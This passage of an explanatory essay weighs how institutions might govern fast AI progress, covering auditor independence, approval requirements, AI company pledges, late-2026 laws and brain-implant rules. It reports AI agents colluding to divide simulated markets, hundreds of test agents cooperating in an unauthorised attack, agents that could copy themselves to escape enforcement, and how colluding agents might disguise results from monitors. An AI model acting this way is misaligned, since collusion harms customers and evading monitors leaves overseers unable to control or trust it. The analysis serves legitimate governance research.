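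At first, only people who could afford it would be able to merge with machines, particularly if merging required an expensive gene therapy, as Merge Labs' method might. Joy feared that genetic engineering could divide people into separate and unequal species and so threaten the idea of equality on which democracy depends. Implants would raise the same problem if they gave a large and lasting advantage, but they might cause no more inequality than expensive schools if the advantage were small or prices fell quickly.

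### Wide access and the cost of delay

The strongest reply to fears of concentrated power is to give AI to as many people as possible. A tenant could get good legal advice, a journalist could check a government's accounts, and a small hospital could defend its computers. Restrictions would limit the best systems to licence holders. Hyperdimensional argues that strict limits would also require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, which would themselves concentrate power.

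How far this works depends on the kind of access. A subscription spreads the use of AI, but the company can cancel it and always has the newest model first. A model that anyone can download gives its users more independence, though nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Even then, a company running a million copies has far more power than a citizen who can afford to run one.

Wide access also helps much more against some dangers than others. If a million people have an AI that finds software flaws, most of them will use it to protect themselves, and their repairs help everyone. But if the AI can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, one person is enough to cause a disaster, even if everyone else means well. One can therefore consistently want most AI abilities to be widely available and a few to be restricted to very few people, though someone must still control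 the restricted ones.

Delay can also do harm. About 60 million people die every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI-driven research could greatly extend healthy lives. If AI would lead to a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, postponing that cure by a year would result in about a million more deaths. Bostrom argues this most forcefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. In many of his models, the best plan for people alive today is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

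Critics can answer that AI doesn't need every dangerous ability to advance medicine. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal, though it can't hack computers or command an army. A delay limited to the most dangerous systems might therefore cause fewer deaths than Bostrom's comparison suggests, though it would still cause some if general systems turned out to be much better at finding cures. His argument also depends on people receiving the treatments. A group that had taken power with AI, and no longer needed anyone else's work or consent, could keep the treatments for itself.

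## Whether institutions could govern either course

Joy's warning about runaway technology drew a reply within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, agreed that the dangers deserved serious thought. But they argued that Joy saw nothing to restrain technology because he had looked at it in isolation and left out governments, courts, markets and protest movements, which they thought could restrain it.

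Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100 when the longer version of the reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), appeared. Reactors worked, but regulators, protesters, worried neighbours and arms treaties slowed their spread. Brown and Duguid thought forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

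Another of their examples, genetically modified crops, has held up less well. In 2000, boycotts and protests seemed to be stopping the crops. Yet farmers planted about four times as much land with them in 2019 as in 2000, though very little of it was in Europe. Public resistance did more to change where farmers grew the crops than to stop them. Such patchy control would do little against a dangerous AI system, which people can use from anywhere.

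Brown and Duguid also thought artificial life would pose no real threat to society until it could do things like pass a law, survive a committee meeting or "engineer a cartel". AI agents have since formed cartels, at least in simulated markets.

The people who slowed nuclear power also had an advantage that AI regulators lack. A reactor takes years to build on a visible site, and its owner needs a licence. A data centre is visible too, but nobody can tell from outside whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

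### How quickly AI spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect society to take decades to absorb AI, as it did electricity. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

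Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it useless as an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and regulation, to keep adoption slow in these fields.

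The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. The project's forecasters, who expect AI to start improving itself within about a decade, cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. They add that an intelligence explosion needs very few adopters. AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and free to use a new model for research as soon as they have it.

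The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about the explosion itself. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would delay AI's benefits for most people, but it wouldn't slow a loop of AI improving AI inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But a company that lets its best model run research and write code has already deployed it, without the outside buyers and regulators who insist on caution in their examples.

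Misuse is another exception, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, and help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They think keeping dangerous models out of circulation would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. But resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and companies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination.

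Institutions might have to work much faster than they ever have. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. States agreed on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If a century's progress took a decade, the equivalent period would be a little over two years. AI could help officials work faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people can't always leave these decisions to future AI systems, partly because some will have to be made before those systems are ready. Even Agüera y Arcas, one of the essayists who expect a hybrid society, says that legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*).

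### What institutional alignment needs

Evans and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom in support of institutional alignment, their plan to govern AI agents through roles, rules and mutual checks. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. These communities had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders. The users also expected to live alongside one another for years. AI agents can copy themselves and disappear after an hour's work, so designers would have to create the stable membership that these communities already had.

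Institutional alignment starts with defined roles, because nobody can tell whether an agent has exceeded its authority unless someone has set its limits. In a real court, it also matters a great deal who fills each role, though Evans and colleagues' courtroom example plays this down. Governments vet judges, expect them to step aside from cases involving their relatives, and can remove them for taking bribes. Without similar checks, an agent could follow every step of its role while serving a hidden aim.

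Enforcing the rules also requires identifiable agents. Suppose an agent makes ten copies of itself, one copy commits fraud, and the owner deletes all eleven. Investigators have no agent left to examine, and the owner can start the same model again under a new name. Governments could require every agent to have an identity it can't forge and a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Brown and Duguid noted in 2001 that society would need to know who was responsible when autonomous programs did damage. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that online platforms could also demand records of each agent's design, training data and objectives. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, so registration would work best where an agent needs something from an institution, such as a bank account or access to a market.

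In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents under test cooperated in an unauthorised attack. This supports the view that correcting agents one at a time is not enough, because the danger came partly from what they did as a group. But it weakens the hope that agents will police one another, since they can also cooperate to break the rules. Institutional alignment therefore needs auditors and enforcers that the agents can't recruit.

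### A cartel of AI firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforced rules could stop AI agents from colluding. In each run, language models controlled two simulated companies and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. Making more of a product lowered its price.

A simplified market shows why companies might collude. Suppose two companies can each make two products at no cost, and each product's price is £12 minus £1 for every unit of it on the market. If the companies compete in both products, each makes four units of each, the price is £4, and each company earns £32. If each company makes only one product, and a different one from its rival, it sells six units at £6 and earns £36, while customers pay 50% more per unit. The companies don't have to communicate, because each can see from the market what the other is doing.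 In an earlier study that the researchers set out to replicate, language models divided markets in this way without any instruction to collude.

The researchers compared three sets of conditions:

- In the ungoverned market, the companies faced no rules against collusion.
- In another version, the models' instructions included a written ban on it.
- In the governed market, a public document listed the rules, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the companies' decisions directly.

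Each version ran 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the ungoverned runs and five of the runs with enforcement. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

For these models, penalties worked where instructions did not, which supports Evans and colleagues. But the experiment gave the institution several advantages. It faced only two companies, which couldn't vanish and return under other names, and its enforcer had no interests of its own. The enforcer and the researchers also both looked for collusion in market results, so the companies could have learned to make their results look competitive.

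Real regulators would also have to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Customers may benefit if two delivery companies' agents agree to share a half-empty lorry, but they will probably pay more if the agents agree on which towns each company will serve.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Evans and colleagues recognise that somebody has to audit the auditors. Experience with human auditors suggests that their honesty depends heavily on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit.

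In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues stopped a random group of factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Instead, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluators is using the same arrangement that the experiment replaced.

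AI auditors might be captured even if nobody bribes them. A system rented from the company under audit could be biased in that company's favour. Copies of a system also share its blind spots. Two auditors that each catch 90% of violations would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but only 90% if one were a copy of the other.

Auditors need a source of income that the company they audit doesn't control. They also need deep access, because without it they may miss a model's hidden goal. But that access can weaken their independence, since auditors who work inside a company for years may come to see its problems as its staff do. Rotating auditors would help, but it would also lose some expertise.

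### Approval as a brake

Institutions can also slow a powerful system by requiring permission for important steps. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas, with more intelligent agents wasting fewer tests. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible advances required authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast.

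The lead shrinks because both agents wait equally long for permission. If one needs 86 hours of work and the other needs 10, adding a 32-hour wait makes the totals 118 and 42 hours, so the faster agent is only 2.8 times as fast instead of 8.6. For the same reason, a ten-minute human check becomes a commercial disadvantage as AI speeds up, and companies want to remove the delay that the regulator's rule is meant to create.

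The simulation assumes that the agent can't evade or hurry the approval. Luuk therefore puts more weight on limiting what systems can do and know than on limiting their intelligence. An agent can design chemicals, for instance, without being allowed to order them. Luuk also accepts that barriers are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

Approval steps also require someone who can judge what to approve. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that experienced judges already tend to defer to simple programs that label a defendant as high-risk. People would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing that a still more capable successor is safe.

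In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for allowing recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. If specialists disagree this much, an official asked to approve self-improvement has little basis for deciding, although a required delay would still give people time to notice trouble.

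### Promises and laws in late 2026

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended three priorities for governments:

1. Find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could embed auditors in them and make them report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.
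2. Develop ways to steer and slow an explosion. These could include safety requirements, a speed limit on capability growth, isolated computers for AI research, the power to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements that each side can verify.
3. Prepare society. Governments could make sure that AI follows the law, help citizens and public bodies detect and contest unlawful uses of it, and write emergency plans for cyber attacks, biological incidents, job losses and loss of control.

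Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes the paper's warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Governments would therefore have to give themselves the power to slow AI development before knowing whether they would use it. Limiting the speed of development would also require an agreed measure of capability, and outsiders can't yet reliably measure the capability of systems inside a company.

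So far, companies have offered mostly promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

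That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

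Axios reported a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training in August, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had stopped training its latest models until it had more safeguards. So a company can pause training despite competitive pressure. But both pauses followed incidents involving OpenAI's own agents, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but his appointment does not make the accord binding. If each company chose and paid its own auditor,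 that auditor would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company kept in its own laboratory and used to build a successor.

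The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and court decisions, are close to what Evans and colleagues want for a hybrid society. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 and August 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast by the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, the rules will take effect after the explosion has begun.

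California has come closest to regulating the loop itself. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law has required large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for any large developer. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April.

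These laws make AI companies disclose more, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models. They carry out part of what Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking AI progress, and very little of what they recommend for slowing it.

### Rules for brain devices

Implants fall under different rules. In the United States, the FDA must approve an implant before a company can sell it, which usually requires years of trials. Those trials test whether the device is safe and medically effective, but they don't determine who may use the data it records or whether patients will have support if the manufacturer goes out of business.

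In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, advises against non-medical use of the technology on children, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

Some places already have laws protecting brain data. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado's law covers such data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it might not cover a company that studies users' brain activity to learn what holds their attention. California's law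 has no such condition, but in most cases companies have to limit their use of the data only if consumers ask them to.

Privacy laws do little about devices that write to the brain. A patient can refuse to share recordings, but may be unable to tell whether a software update has changed their mood or preferences. Regulators would need access to the software and a record of every signal it sent. Patients would also need a guarantee of continued support, perhaps financed by a fund that manufacturers had to pay into before selling an implant. For uploads, lawmakers would first have to decide whether a digital mind is a person or its owner's property.

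### Measures for one course or both

Governments don't have to know which vision is right before they act, because several measures would help under either.

| Measure | Explosion inside one company | Hybrid society | Brain implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently paid auditors with full access | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Mandatory incident reports | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Strict limits on what a system can access or change | Useful | Useful | Useful |
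| Power to slow or stop training | Essential | Little effect on agents already in use | Little effect |
| Registered agents with a responsible owner | Little effect, since the owner is known | Essential | Little effect |
| Rules against collusion between agents | Little effect on a single owner | Essential | Little effect |
| Neural-data and support rules | No effect | No effect | Essential |

The sharpest disagreement is over the power to slow or stop training. Evans and colleagues fear policies against a technology that may never exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic controls would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. These are good reasons not to order a long pause on weak evidence, but they count less against preparing for one, because reporting rules and a tested way to halt a training run cost far less than stopping the industry. The reports would also help show whether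 a pause was justified.

Registration and anti-collusion rules would be worth having even without an intelligence explosion, since companies already use agents to buy, sell and negotiate. But these rules would not protect people from a single company whose agents all obeyed the same executives. To guard against that, governments would need auditors inside the company and the legal power to act on what the auditors found.

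Current rules also slow implants more than AI. An implant needs years of human trials before anyone can buy it, while American law requires no comparable approval before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. If merger is supposed to help people keep up with AI, a government could speed up the trials, which would put patients at greater risk, or slow AI development.
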